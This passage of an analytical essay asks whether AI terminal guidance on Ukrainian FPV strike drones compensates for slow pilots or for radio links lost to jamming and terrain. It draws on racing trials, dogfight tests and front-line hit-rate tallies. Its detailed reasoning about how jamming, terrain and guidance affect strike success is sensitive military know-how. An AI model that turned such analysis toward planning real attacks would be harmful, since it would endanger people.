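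A drone flying at 25 meters per second takes 8 to 12 seconds to cross a jammed zone of 200 to 300 meters, and its pilot can't steer during that time. The truck from the earlier example moves 120 to 180 meters in those seconds, too far for the pilot to aim ahead of it reliably. Even a parked vehicle is harder to hit, because a drone that coasts the last 250 meters in a straight line with its heading off by 2 degrees misses by almost 9 meters. Ten seconds without control is about 45 times an expert's reaction time, so faster reflexes would not help in this attack.

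Software on the drone can follow the target across the jammed zone because a radio jammer doesn't stop a camera from working. ZIR, a Ukrainian company that makes an add-on computer and camera for strike drones, told CSIS that its system locks on from 1 kilometer away and follows targets moving at up to 64 kilometers an hour with a precision of about 90 centimeters. A drone flying at 25 meters per second would lock on 40 seconds before impact, well outside the jammed zone. CSIS describes no trial that checked ZIR's figures.

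Terrain can cut the signal even without a jammer. Suppose the pilot's antenna stands 5 meters above flat ground, 8 kilometers from the target, and a row of 15-meter trees grows 300 meters short of the target. A straight line from the antenna over the treetops passes about 15 meters above the target, so the drone loses its clear path to the antenna below that height. In a 30-degree dive at 25 meters per second, it falls the last 15 meters in 1.2 seconds. If the obstacle is instead a 60-meter hill 1 kilometer short of the target, the drone loses its clear path at 68 meters and flies for more than 5 seconds without one. In a 10-degree dive, that becomes almost 16 seconds.

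A pilot can shorten this gap by diving more steeply, and radio waves bend slightly around obstacles, so the picture may fade before it disappears. Still, a hill that blocks the signal can interrupt a pilot's control for as many seconds as a portable jammer can.

### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing offers the clearest comparison of human and machine speed because people and software fly similar aircraft through the same gates, but it tests far more than reflexes. At 28 meters per second, a drone flies more than 6 meters during an expert's reaction time, and the gates at one recent competition were 1.5 meters wide. A pilot therefore can't fly such a course by reacting to each gate as it appears.

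Kaufmann and colleagues, from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs, gave three human champions a week to practice on a 75-meter indoor course with seven gates. Their autonomous software, Swift, then raced each champion over three laps, using only onboard sensors and computing. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human. It left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average. It also gained time in tight turns, and the researchers suggest that it had learned to plan over a longer stretch of the course than people do. Reaction time therefore explains only part of the lead. Swift also had an inertial sensor to measure its own motion, which a remote pilot lacks, though the human pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often.

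Swift lost ten races, but it was slower than the human in only two of them. It hit a gate in four and its opponent in the other four. Human pilots could crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, but the researchers had not trained Swift to recover. Swift also needed the course to look much as it had in training.

In April 2025, an AI drone from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands became the first to beat human pilots in an independently organized race. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with one camera, an inertial sensor and a small neural network that sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The organizers in Abu Dhabi supplied the aircraft and banned external tracking. The drone completed two laps of an 11-gate course in as little as 16.56 seconds, reached 28 meters per second and beat three world-champion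 pilots in knockout heats. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, reported the work's publication in *Science Robotics* in October 2026.

The three heats provide limited evidence about speed because the organizers recorded no finishing time for the human in any of them, or for the AI in the final. Two of the beaten pilots finished other heats, with best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds, so the Delft drone was probably faster as well as luckier. The same two pilots had eliminated AI drones from other teams. The Delft team also had to trade reliability for speed. The controller that won its solo time trial finished five of seven flights, while its most reliable controller succeeded in 88 percent of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds to complete the course.

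In the next season's final, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Kim often let the AI lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, the AI drone clipped a gate and could not recover. The institute published this account of its own team's defeat, so it had little reason to exaggerate the human's performance. Bernama reported that the losing drone had flown the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds. A senior researcher on the team said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from a nearby drone could make the AI drone lose control. Smoke, debris and other aircraft could cause similar trouble in combat.

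In a newer trial, software again beat a human champion's times. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind, tested an AI against five-time Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In solo flights of three laps, the AI's best time was 16.07 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.11. Their best first laps differed by 1.09 seconds, slightly more than the 1.04-second gap between their best full times, which suggests that the AI gained nearly all its lead in the first lap. If it were reacting faster than Schaepper at every turn, its lead would probably have kept growing in the later laps.

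Schaepper completed every solo run, but in five races against one AI drone completed an average of only 53 percent of the course before crashing, while the AI always finished. The researchers think that trailing the AI pushed the pilot to take risks. Software may therefore be steadier as well as faster than human pilots, though five races with one pilot are weak evidence. The AI also received its own position and its rivals' positions from an external motion-capture system, which would not be available on a battlefield.

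Software also takes time to reach a decision. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) compared a racing planner that predicts how its opponent will respond with a simpler one that doesn't. The predictive planner did better at moderate speeds but lost its advantage at higher ones because its calculations took too long. The researchers moved most of the computation into training, which produced a version that decided about 14 times faster and beat both. For weapons, this implies that a machine's speed depends on the function it performs. A small network can steer very quickly, while software that has to search a scene and compare possible targets may need longer.

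None of these races involved a jammer, a disguised target or a decision about what to attack. The Delft system relied heavily on the gates' rectangular shape. It could not detect other drones and hit one in a four-drone race. Racing shows that onboard software can steer faster than a champion on a known course, but an army attacking parked trucks would gain little from that speed.

### Simulated and real dogfights

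Air combat fits the speed argument more closely because the opponent maneuvers to defeat the pilot. In August 2020, in the AlphaDogfight contest run by the US research agency DARPA, software from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds in a simulator. But the simulator gave the software perfect information about its opponent's position, and the software won with head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules prohibit as too dangerous. Better aim and riskier tactics may have contributed as much to its wins as reaction time did.

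DARPA and the US Air Force later tested such software in a real aircraft. In 2023, it flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, with safety pilots aboard the test aircraft. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, they would close 2,000 feet in just over a second, and a human reaction of 220 milliseconds would take up almost a fifth of that time. The flights showed that software could maneuver safely near a crewed jet, but DARPA did not publish who won, so they provide no public measure of the software's advantage over a pilot.

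Both programs show why an air force might want a machine to do the flying in a close dogfight. They are of little help in understanding FPV attacks, where the target is usually on the ground and can't outmaneuver the drone. A pilot in an F-16 also has no remote-control link to lose, so the trials offer no way to compare reaction speed with jamming.

### Trials against jammers

The best-documented jamming trial tested the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American defense company Shield AI. The company sent a small batch to Ukraine in early summer 2024. According to CSIS, those aircraft coped with jamming mainly through frequency hopping and more powerful links. Later that year, Shield AI demonstrated V-BATs with its Hivemind software, which estimates an aircraft's position from cameras and inertial sensors when satellite navigation fails. The drone passed a flight test at a Ukrainian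 range against seven powerful jammers operating at once.

In a second phase, Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT about 40 kilometers behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometers into contested territory. It found a battery of Buk air-defense missiles and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. The mission supports the case for onboard navigation under jamming. It does not show a drone completing an attack alone, because people still decided what to strike and the drone needed a working link at some point to send the coordinates.

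CSIS does not report the jammers' power, the number of flights or what counted as passing. It also does not describe a comparison flight by a V-BAT without Hivemind against the same seven jammers, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the software and how much from the radio. Shield AI had an obvious interest in a good result. Ukraine's military later ordered more than 200 of the company's drones, but the V-BAT's ability to stay in the air for 8 to 10 hours was also a selling point.

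A reconnaissance drone that loses its link need not decide on its own to attack. In a Modern War Institute article, Corbett proposes a drone that loses contact with its operator, searches areas chosen before launch and then flies back until it can transmit what it found. Corbett reports no test of this. If the drone has to fly back 5 kilometers at 100 kilometers an hour, its report is delayed by 3 minutes. A commander planning an artillery strike on a parked launcher may accept that delay. An FPV drone 250 meters from a truck usually can't turn back and try again, because its battery is running down and the truck is moving.

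The largest recent American trials were the Gauntlets, contests in the Pentagon's program to buy small attack drones. The first began in February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, with 26 manufacturers, and none of its scored missions included jamming. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the ranking combined industrial capacity, mission performance and ratings from the soldiers who flew the drones. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the London company Skycutter won with 99.3 points, about 12 more than the runner-up. Because the score included industrial capacity, that lead doesn't show whether Skycutter's drones hit more targets.

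The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson in Colorado, was more demanding. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers*, reports that Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company, built the event's counter-drone environment. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, quotes officials as saying that all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones had reached 10 kilometers in the first contest. Better batteries, radios, antennas or onboard navigation could each have produced that improvement. Harper doesn't report hit rates with jammers on and off, or separate results for drones that steered themselves and those a pilot flew to the end.

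Such data are scarce partly because there are few suitable test sites. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reported that most commercial firms had no access to ranges with the conditions their products would face in the field. Small samples are another difficulty. According to the War Department, each company brought 20 drones to the qualifier for the second Gauntlet. If each drone made one attack and half hit, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

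To separate the effects of slow human reactions from those of lost links, a trial would need to test the same drone in all four combinations of terminal guidance on or off and jammer on or off, against both parked and moving vehicles. If guidance helped only when the jammer was on, the problem would be the lost link. If it helped just as much with the jammer off, the cause would be the pilot, the ordinary delay in the link or the terrain. The trial would measure what guidance is useful for, but an army might still buy it for another reason, such as shorter training.

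### Dividing latency between the pilot and the link

The two explanations overlap on latency, but it is possible to estimate each one's share. The table shows how far a drone would miss the same truck, crossing at 15 meters per second, if nobody leads the target. It covers a good link like the one in the remote-driving experiment and the 2-second delay from Ukraine. The row for software on the ground removes the human's delay but keeps the link's, although nobody is known to fly FPV drones this way.

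| Who steers | Good link (0.07 s) | Poor link (2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert pilot (0.22 s)** | 4.4 m | 33 m |
| **Software on the ground (0.04 s)** | 1.7 m | 31 m |
| **Software on the drone (0.04 s)** | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |

The pilot causes about three-quarters of the delay over a good link but only a tenth over a poor one. Replacing the pilot removes most of the miss distance when the link is good. The delays that CSIS cites as a reason for terminal guidance against fast vehicles therefore come far more from the link than from human reflexes, even when no enemy is jamming it.

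Human reaction time is the limit in close combat between maneuvering aircraft and in interceptions where the target does something unexpected in the last second. The control link is the limit in attacks on parked or slow vehicles near a jammer or behind a hill, where the pilot has plenty of time to react but can't steer. Both can limit attacks on fast ground vehicles, and which matters more depends on the quality of the link. If a fiber-optic cable keeps the link's delay to a tenth of a second or less, a skilled pilot who aims ahead of the target should be able to hit most moving trucks without terminal guidance.

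## Hit and loss rates reported from the front in Ukraine

Only records from the front show how often each cause of failure occurs in combat. Jajcay kept such a record in 2024 and 2025 while serving in one of the sectors of the Donbas with the heaviest fighting. A sortie counted as a success only if the drone hit its intended target and exploded, and 43 percent succeeded. Enemy jamming caused 31 percent to fail. About 3 percent failed because Ukrainian forces switched on their own jammers without warning the team, and at least 3 percent because another drone interfered with the signal. In about 10 percent, the drone hit the target but the charge did not explode.

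Jajcay was not selling drones. The article argues against NATO armies buying FPV drones, so Jajcay had some reason to emphasize failures but little reason to favor one cause over another. Still, drone crews may attribute some failures to jamming because that is easier than blaming a colleague.

### One hundred sorties

| Outcome | Sorties per 100 | Could a faster pilot have helped? |
|---|---|---|
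| **Hit the target and exploded** | 43 | Not needed |
| **Lost to enemy jamming** | 31 | No |
| **Lost to Ukrainian jamming** | about 3 | No |
| **Lost to interference from another drone** | at least 3 | No |
| **Hit the target but did not explode** | about 10 | No |
| **Everything else** | at most about 10 | In some cases |

Jajcay gives no figure for "everything else", so it is calculated here by subtraction. It has to cover missed targets, crashes into trees and power lines, batteries that died in flight and drones that soldiers shot down. Slow reactions could explain only some of the misses and crashes, so if the categories are right, human slowness caused fewer than 10 failures per 100 sorties. Lost links caused about 37, nearly two-thirds of all 57 failures.

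Of the 63 sorties that kept their link, 43 succeeded, or 68 percent. If the other 37 had kept theirs and succeeded at the same rate, they would have added 25 hits, for a total of 68 per 100. If the jamming had remained but nothing under "everything else" had gone wrong, 10 more drones would have reached their targets and about 8 of them would have exploded, for a total of 51. A perfect link would therefore add about three times as many hits as perfect flying, even though the second estimate assumes that perfect flying would also prevent every dead battery.

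The 68 percent is probably too high. It assumes that the jammed drones would otherwise have hit as often as the rest, but armies put jammers around things they value, and they may protect the same things with metal screens and soldiers carrying shotguns. It also assumes a working link for the whole flight, whereas terminal guidance helps only after lock-on. Jajcay doesn't report where the drones were when they lost their signal, but if half of the 37 losses came after the pilot could have locked on, guidance would have raised the hit rate to about 56 percent.

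The article doesn't give the number of sorties, so the size of the random error is also unknown. If there were 200, chance could move the 43 percent figure by about 7 points either way. An error that size would not close the gap between 37 link failures and 10 others. Commanders also sometimes made the team fly when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, and a more cautious command would have lost fewer of the same drones to jamming.

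### Where slow pilots could be missing from the count

Jajcay writes that even experienced operators "routinely miss their targets" and hit obstacles. That is hard to reconcile with a remainder of 10 percent or less, which also has to include dead batteries and gunfire. Some pilot errors may therefore have been counted as jamming, since a pilot who clips a tree just as the video breaks up could honestly report either cause.

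Terrain also makes the count less certain, because it can block a low-flying drone's signal without any jamming. Iaroslav Kalinin, head of the Ukrainian electronic warfare company Infozahyst, told European Security & Defence that the zone dominated by FPV drones is "a line of radio horizon". Jajcay has no separate category for signals lost this way. If the team attributed these losses to jamming, the 31 percent figure is too high but the total for lost links is right. If it counted them as misses, lost links caused more than 37 failures and pilots caused fewer than 10.

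The choice of targets is a bigger problem with using this tally against the speed argument. The vast majority of sorties went to targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit. A vehicle already hit by a mortar is less likely to swerve, so these missions rarely tested reaction speed. In fewer than 10% of sorties, the team made a precision strike that no other weapon could have made.

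Slow engagement may be one reason for that pattern. The team needed at least 15 minutes, in which time a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour covers 10 kilometers. Commanders who know this have little reason to request an FPV drone against a passing truck, and hit rates don't include missions that were never requested. Terminal guidance would do almost nothing for those missions, though.

The team also refused many requests because of weather, technical faults or interference. Jajcay estimates that success drops to between 20 and 30 percent if these refusals count as failures, which implies that the team refused between 43 and 115 requests for every 100 sorties it flew. The article doesn't divide the refusals by cause, but Ukrainian jamming alone sometimes grounded the drones for hours. None of the stated reasons involves pilots' reactions, so slow pilots can account for the failure of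 at most about 5 to 7 percent of all requests.

One team's record can thus produce very different success rates, depending on what is counted in the denominator. About a quarter of the team's drones had a fault that prevented takeoff, most often in the radio receiver or video transmitter. The table counts all of these drones as unrepairable, although a software update sometimes fixed the fault.

| Successful strikes as a share of | Rate |
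|---|---|
| **Requests from command** | 20–30% |
| **Drones delivered to the team** | about 32% |
| **Sorties flown** | 43% |
| **Sorties in which the link held** | about 68% |
| **Drones that hit the target, including duds** | about 81% |

A manufacturer could quote 81 percent and a critic 20 percent without either one inventing anything.

### The claimed jump from terminal guidance

CSIS reports a far larger effect than the calculation from Jajcay's tally suggests. Several of its interviewees, from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies, agreed that onboard guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Their agreement makes the figures more credible, but some of them had products to sell, and people in a small industry repeat each other's numbers.

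A Ukrainian official forecast the upper figure before it was reported as a result, predicting to Reuters in July 2024 that AI-operated FPV drones could reach hit rates of around 80 percent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story from that November, includes the prediction and quotes the deputy defense minister as saying that units were using the systems in a targeted way in special operations.

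The official and the CSIS study differ on which pilots the lower hit rates describe. The official said that the rate for most FPV units had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, and to as low as 10 percent for new pilots. Operators in the CSIS study gave 10 to 15 percent as the usual rate for small, cheap FPV drones, and 30 to 50 percent as the rate for highly skilled operators. A rate of 80 percent is therefore 1.6 to 2.7 times the ordinary rate if ordinary units hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, but five to eight times if they hit 10 to 15 percent of the time. CSIS itself describes the gain as three to four times, which fits its own figures only if the unguided rate was about 20 percent.

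Other accounts support the higher starting point. In Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*, Robert Brovdi, then commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, put the rate at 20 to 40 percent for both armies. He blamed the failures on faulty electronics, charges that explode in flight, jamming and small-arms fire, and did not mention slow pilots. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, gives a typical range of 20 to 50 percent from Ukrainian sources and describes the data as fragmentary. Jajcay's 43 percent falls within that range. An unguided rate of 10 to 20 percent looks too low for the front as a whole, though it may be true of beginners or heavily jammed sectors.

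Unexploded charges are another reason to doubt that guidance alone produced the jump. In Jajcay's tally, about 19 percent of the drones that hit their targets failed to explode. At that rate, guided drones would have to hit their targets in 86 to 99 percent of sorties to succeed in 70 to 80 percent, even though some would surely lose their signal before the pilot had found anything to lock onto. The guided drones may have had more reliable charges, or the interviewees may have counted duds as successes.

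The CSIS figures may also measure success from lock-on rather than from launch. Suppose 40 out of 100 guided drones fail before the pilot locks onto a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The success rate is 75 percent after lock-on but 45 percent from launch, hardly better than the rate Jajcay's team achieved. CSIS doesn't say which rate it reports. It does say that Ukrainian forces expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", a looser standard than hitting a chosen point on a tank.

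Guided drones were also not a fair sample of the fleet. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If commanders gave them to their best crews, or saved them for targets that stood out, their success rate would be higher even if the software made no difference. For example, a hypothetical pilot who hits 60 percent of parked vehicles and 20 percent of moving ones will hit 56 percent overall if one target in ten is moving, but 40 percent if half of them are.

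Target selection can also bias hit rates against guided drones. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of guidance software, told Reuters that its product had made it worthwhile to attack jammer-protected targets that crews had previously left alone because of the cost. A crew that starts attacking such targets may see its hit rate fall even though the software works as intended.

### Reports from people who flew guided drones

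The maker of the Bumblebee drone also claims a high direct-hit rate, over 70 percent, in a sales pamphlet obtained by The New York Times, according to DroneXL (2026). The newspaper's article, partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says the pamphlet reported more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. If the rate covered all of those flights, the margin of error from chance would be only about 3 points, so the doubt is about which flights the company included and what it counted as a hit.

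A Russian Telegram channel that analyzes Ukrainian drones gave a higher figure, crediting the partly AI-guided Hornet with a success rate above 80 percent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Russian analysts have no reason to advertise a Ukrainian product, but people under attack notice drones that arrive more readily than those that crash on the way, which could inflate the figure. The Hornet is also a longer-range weapon that Ukraine uses against supply convoys, so its success rate doesn't show how often FPV drones succeed near the trenches.

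Soldiers disagree about how much guidance software helps. Pavlov and Hunder interviewed a pilot with the call sign Mex for Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025). Mex had struck what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometers away and said the team "simply could not hit it" without guidance. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit told Forbes, in remarks summarized by Euromaidan Press, that a couple of tests were "quite inconclusive" because the software could lock on only when the target stood out from its background. The commander said a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could also reach 80 percent.

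These accounts are compatible. At 20 kilometers, a drone near the ground may well be out of radio contact, and then the pilot's skill won't help. On a shorter flight with a strong signal, a good pilot may have little to gain. Neither soldier published a count of successes and failures.

Guided strikes are also unusually hard to verify. When jamming cuts the video, the crew can't see the last seconds of the attack through the drone's camera. NORDA Dynamics' chief operating officer said that crews could not always confirm strikes visually for this reason. By then the company had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its software, and the officer could name three tanks as definitely destroyed, along with many strikes on supply targets. Units that leave unconfirmed attacks out of the count discard the flights in which guidance should help most, while those that assume the drone hit inflate the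 hit rate.

Even a confirmed hit may not disable the target. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* cites data from Ukrainian special operators that stopping one heavily protected armored vehicle takes an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones. At Jajcay's success rate, that many drones would produce four to six hits that detonate. A human pilot who can find the thin armor at the back of a turret may therefore stop a tank with fewer hits than software that aims at the vehicle as a whole.

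### National totals

Ukraine's government publishes much larger numbers, but they cover only hits, not launches. Its Ministry of Defence recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, puts Ukrainian drone consumption that year at an average of more than 200,000 a month, or at least 2.4 million in all. Together, these figures give about one confirmed strike for every three drones consumed, which is close to what commanders report. The ratio isn't a hit rate, because some drones strike more than once and consumption may include reconnaissance drones, which strike nothing. By the ministry's own scoring, the most effective strike system of 2025 was the Vampire, a reusable bomber that can make many strikes before the enemy destroys it.

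The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that strikes nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. The value of Ukraine's drone contracts in the same half-year was twice that of a year earlier. If launches grew as fast as strikes, the hit rate didn't change.

Ukrainian units also receive points for each confirmed strike and exchange them for drones, ground vehicles and jammers, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine records "every single hit", Military Times (2026) reported. Awarding points requires checking hits carefully, but there is little need to count misses. The points also influence what crews attempt. UNITED24 Media reported plans to give extra points for longer-range strikes, which could lower a unit's hit rate simply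 because its pilots try harder shots.

Loss figures are even less useful for this purpose. In May 2023, *Meatgrinder*, a report by the London think tank Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had roughly one major jamming system for every 10 kilometers of front. UAS Vision traced the loss figure to three unnamed Ukrainian officers. FPV attacks were still fairly new, so most of the lost aircraft were probably drones that their crews hoped to get back. FPV drones, by contrast, are lost even when their strikes succeed. The rise from 10,000 drones lost a month to 200,000 used a month therefore reflects Ukraine's greater use of drones and doesn't show whether jamming had become more effective.

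Published videos overstate the hit rate because units choose what to release and leave out many failures, such as drones that crash well short of their targets. Wavell Room (2024) cites a collection of 3,917 filmed Russian FPV attacks up to February 2024, of which about half hit.

Jamming units also have a reputation to protect. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claimed in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppressed up to 95 percent of enemy drones, three times the share that Jajcay attributes to Russian jammers. If that were typical, no more than 5 percent of Russian drones could have hit anything, but Brovdi put the Russian success rate at 20 to 40 percent. The corps published its claim on a day honoring electronic warfare specialists, and "up to" suggests that 95 percent was its best result.

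### What a proper comparison would record

The data for a better estimate probably exist. *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade* (7th Rapid Response Corps, 2026) describes a Ukrainian battalion that records and analyzes every flight, every asset and all the ammunition it uses. The defense ministry has also launched Mission Control, a system to bring drone operations into one database.

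A useful record would begin with the request and give a reason for each refusal. For each flight, it would list the type of target, whether the target was moving, the pilot's experience, the radio and the explosive charge. It would also include the drone's height and its distance from the target when the signal failed. Signal measurements could help show whether a jammer or a hill caused the failure, because a jammer raises the noise while a hill weakens the signal. VGI-9 already displays signal strength and the ratio of signal to noise. A second drone would need to film the end of the attack so that crews could record arrival, impact, explosion and damage separately.

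A unit could test guidance by choosing each target first and then deciding by lot whether to switch the guidance on, so that crews couldn't save guided drones for easy targets. The test would count every launch, including drones that crashed before lock-on. If guidance raised the hit rate from 43 to 68 percent, about 60 flights of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 43 to 56 percent would take about 230 of each. A busy drone battalion could fly that many, but its commander would have to accept leaving working guidance switched off in combat.

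### Jamming, moving targets and weak pilots

CSIS lists pilot skill, jamming, the radio horizon and moving targets as separate reasons why FPV attacks fail, but gives a single figure for the improvement from guidance. Even if that figure is reliable, it doesn't show which of these problems the guidance solved.

By Jajcay's figures, drones that could finish an attack after losing their link would score at most 25 more hits per 100 sorties, or about 13 more if half of the links were lost before the pilot could lock on. Fixing every other problem that guidance could solve would add at most 8 hits per 100, though this limit applies to a team that mostly attacked targets other weapons had already hit.

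The CSIS interviews suggest that operator skill could explain far more of the gain from guidance. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, ordinary missions succeed about 13 percent of the time, missions flown by highly skilled operators about 40 percent, and missions using guided drones about 75 percent. If guidance lets anyone perform as well as a highly skilled operator, almost half of the total gain comes from replacing skill. These numbers are too rough for an exact split, but they suggest that jamming resistance may not explain the whole gain.

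But skill involves much more than quick reactions. An experienced pilot knows where the jammers and hills are, approaches from a better direction and keeps the drone high enough to hold its signal. The Typhoon commander attributed high success partly to good equipment and correct settings. Some of the gap between beginners and experts therefore exists because experts lose the signal less often. The official who told Reuters that new pilots might hit only 10 percent of the time still called jamming the main problem.

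There are no hit rates for moving targets, only opinions. The Typhoon commander thought guidance could be particularly useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of soldiers on roads. Mex described placing the marker near a car from 2 or 3 kilometers away and letting the software adjust to it. Both examples fit the calculation that a delayed signal makes a moving vehicle hard to hit. But neither distinguishes the pilot's delay from the link's delay, so they only weakly support the idea that humans are too slow.

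The decline in hit rates over time favors the lost-link explanation. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology accelerator, said the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing, according to Euromaidan Press. Human reaction times did not get longer during the war, so they can't explain a decline. Worse-trained recruits, faster vehicles or more soldiers with shotguns could have contributed to it, but jamming certainly spread. Reuters reported in 2024 that jammers, which armies once kept for their most valuable equipment, had become common in trenches and on regular vehicles.

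Radios have also changed since Jajcay's team flew with analog signals, when digital links with frequency hopping were still rare. Molloy found that many FPV drones have since switched to digital video and spread over a much wider range of frequencies, which jammers along the front cannot fully cover. A team flying those drones in 2026 might lose well under 31 percent of its sorties to jamming, which would weaken the case for terminal guidance wherever a better radio solves the same problem for less money.

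## What happened when links changed: fiber-optic cables and the Starlink cut-off

Twice in this war, the link between pilot and drone changed abruptly while combat got no faster. Fiber-optic cable, which Russia began using on a large scale in August 2024, gave pilots a connection that jammers can't break. In February 2026, the American company SpaceX blocked Russian forces' Starlink terminals, small antennas that connect to its internet satellites. If armies pursue autonomy because they lose links, the cable should have reduced their interest and the block should have increased it. If they pursue autonomy because humans react too slowly, neither change should have mattered much.

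### A clumsier drone that keeps its pilot

A fiber-optic drone carries a spool of bare glass fiber, thinner than fishing line, with the free end plugged into the pilot's control unit. A converter on the drone turns the camera's picture into light and the pilot's commands back into electrical signals. Because the spool travels with the drone, the fiber settles on the ground behind it, and the drone doesn't have to drag the whole length. Light travels through 20 kilometers of glass in a ten-thousandth of a second, so the cable adds no noticeable delay.

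In most other ways, the cable makes the drone worse. A spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), while Jajcay's radio drones could carry only 1.5 kilograms of explosive. To carry the extra weight, builders made larger drones. David Kirichenko, writing about Kursk for CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes fiber drones with 10-inch propellers instead of 7-inch ones. The larger drones were slower and easier to shoot down, and crews needed longer to prepare them. Loose cable wrapped around the wheels of passing vehicles, and one Ukrainian unit followed cables back to a Russian drone base and struck it.

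The fiber is also hard to handle, and winding it unevenly or too tightly ruins a spool. Russian manufacturers ordered finished spools from China, but Ukrainian companies mostly had to build their own winding machines, and quality varied from batch to batch. One Ukrainian commander told Ukrainska Pravda that a vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

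Russia accepted these drawbacks first. After Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, its troops there depended on a single supply route from the city of Sumy. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, reports that a disproportionate share of the fiber-drone strikes that Russian bloggers published over the following year took place in Kursk. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did, and withdrew in March 2025. Russia also had glide bombs, North Korean troops and only one route to watch, so fiber-optic drones don't explain the whole defeat. But Ukraine, which at first saw no need for such drones, later approved more than 80 designs of its own.

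The speed explanation predicts little of this. Both armies accepted slower drones that take longer to launch because they resist jamming, and pilots still fly them.

Cable did make one kind of attack much faster, though. Russian crews land fiber drones beside supply roads and leave them there until a vehicle approaches, according to *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), a study by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. At an average of 10 meters per second, a drone waiting 100 meters from the road reaches a truck in about 10 seconds, whereas Jajcay's team needed at least 15 minutes. Crews saved that time by placing the drone in advance, and a pilot still flies these attacks, even though the case for removing the pilot should be strong in an engagement that short.

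Cable solves problems other than jamming. It keeps the link working beyond the radio horizon, as The Kyiv Independent notes, and it gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber-optic drones be stopped?* adds that pilots can fly these drones into tunnels and other enclosed spaces. The drones' popularity therefore suggests that armies want a reliable link, but it is weaker evidence that jamming is the only thing that breaks links.

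### How many drones use cable

Estimates of the share of drones that use fiber-optic cable range from 15 to 90 percent, partly because they cover different drones and places. Serhii Melnyk, an analyst at a Ukrainian military center, told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that fiber-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the front. In April, Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of the Ukrainian president's office, gave figures for strike drones alone in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine holds edge over Russia in attack drones, official says* (2026). A drone operator in the Kharkiv region gave the 90 percent estimate in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports an estimate by Frontelligence Insight, a Ukrainian analysis group, for certain key sectors.

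| Date in 2026 | Which drones | Share on cable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | All drones along the front | 15% at most | Ukrainska Pravda |
| **April** | Ukrainian strike drones | 32% | RBC-Ukraine |
| **April** | Russian strike drones | 24% | RBC-Ukraine |
| **May** | Russian attack drones in part of the Kharkiv region | 90% | Gwara Media |
| **August** | Russian FPV drones in key sectors | 60% | Euromaidan Press |
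| **September** | Drones of Ukraine's National Guard | 70%, up from about 20% | Vivdych |

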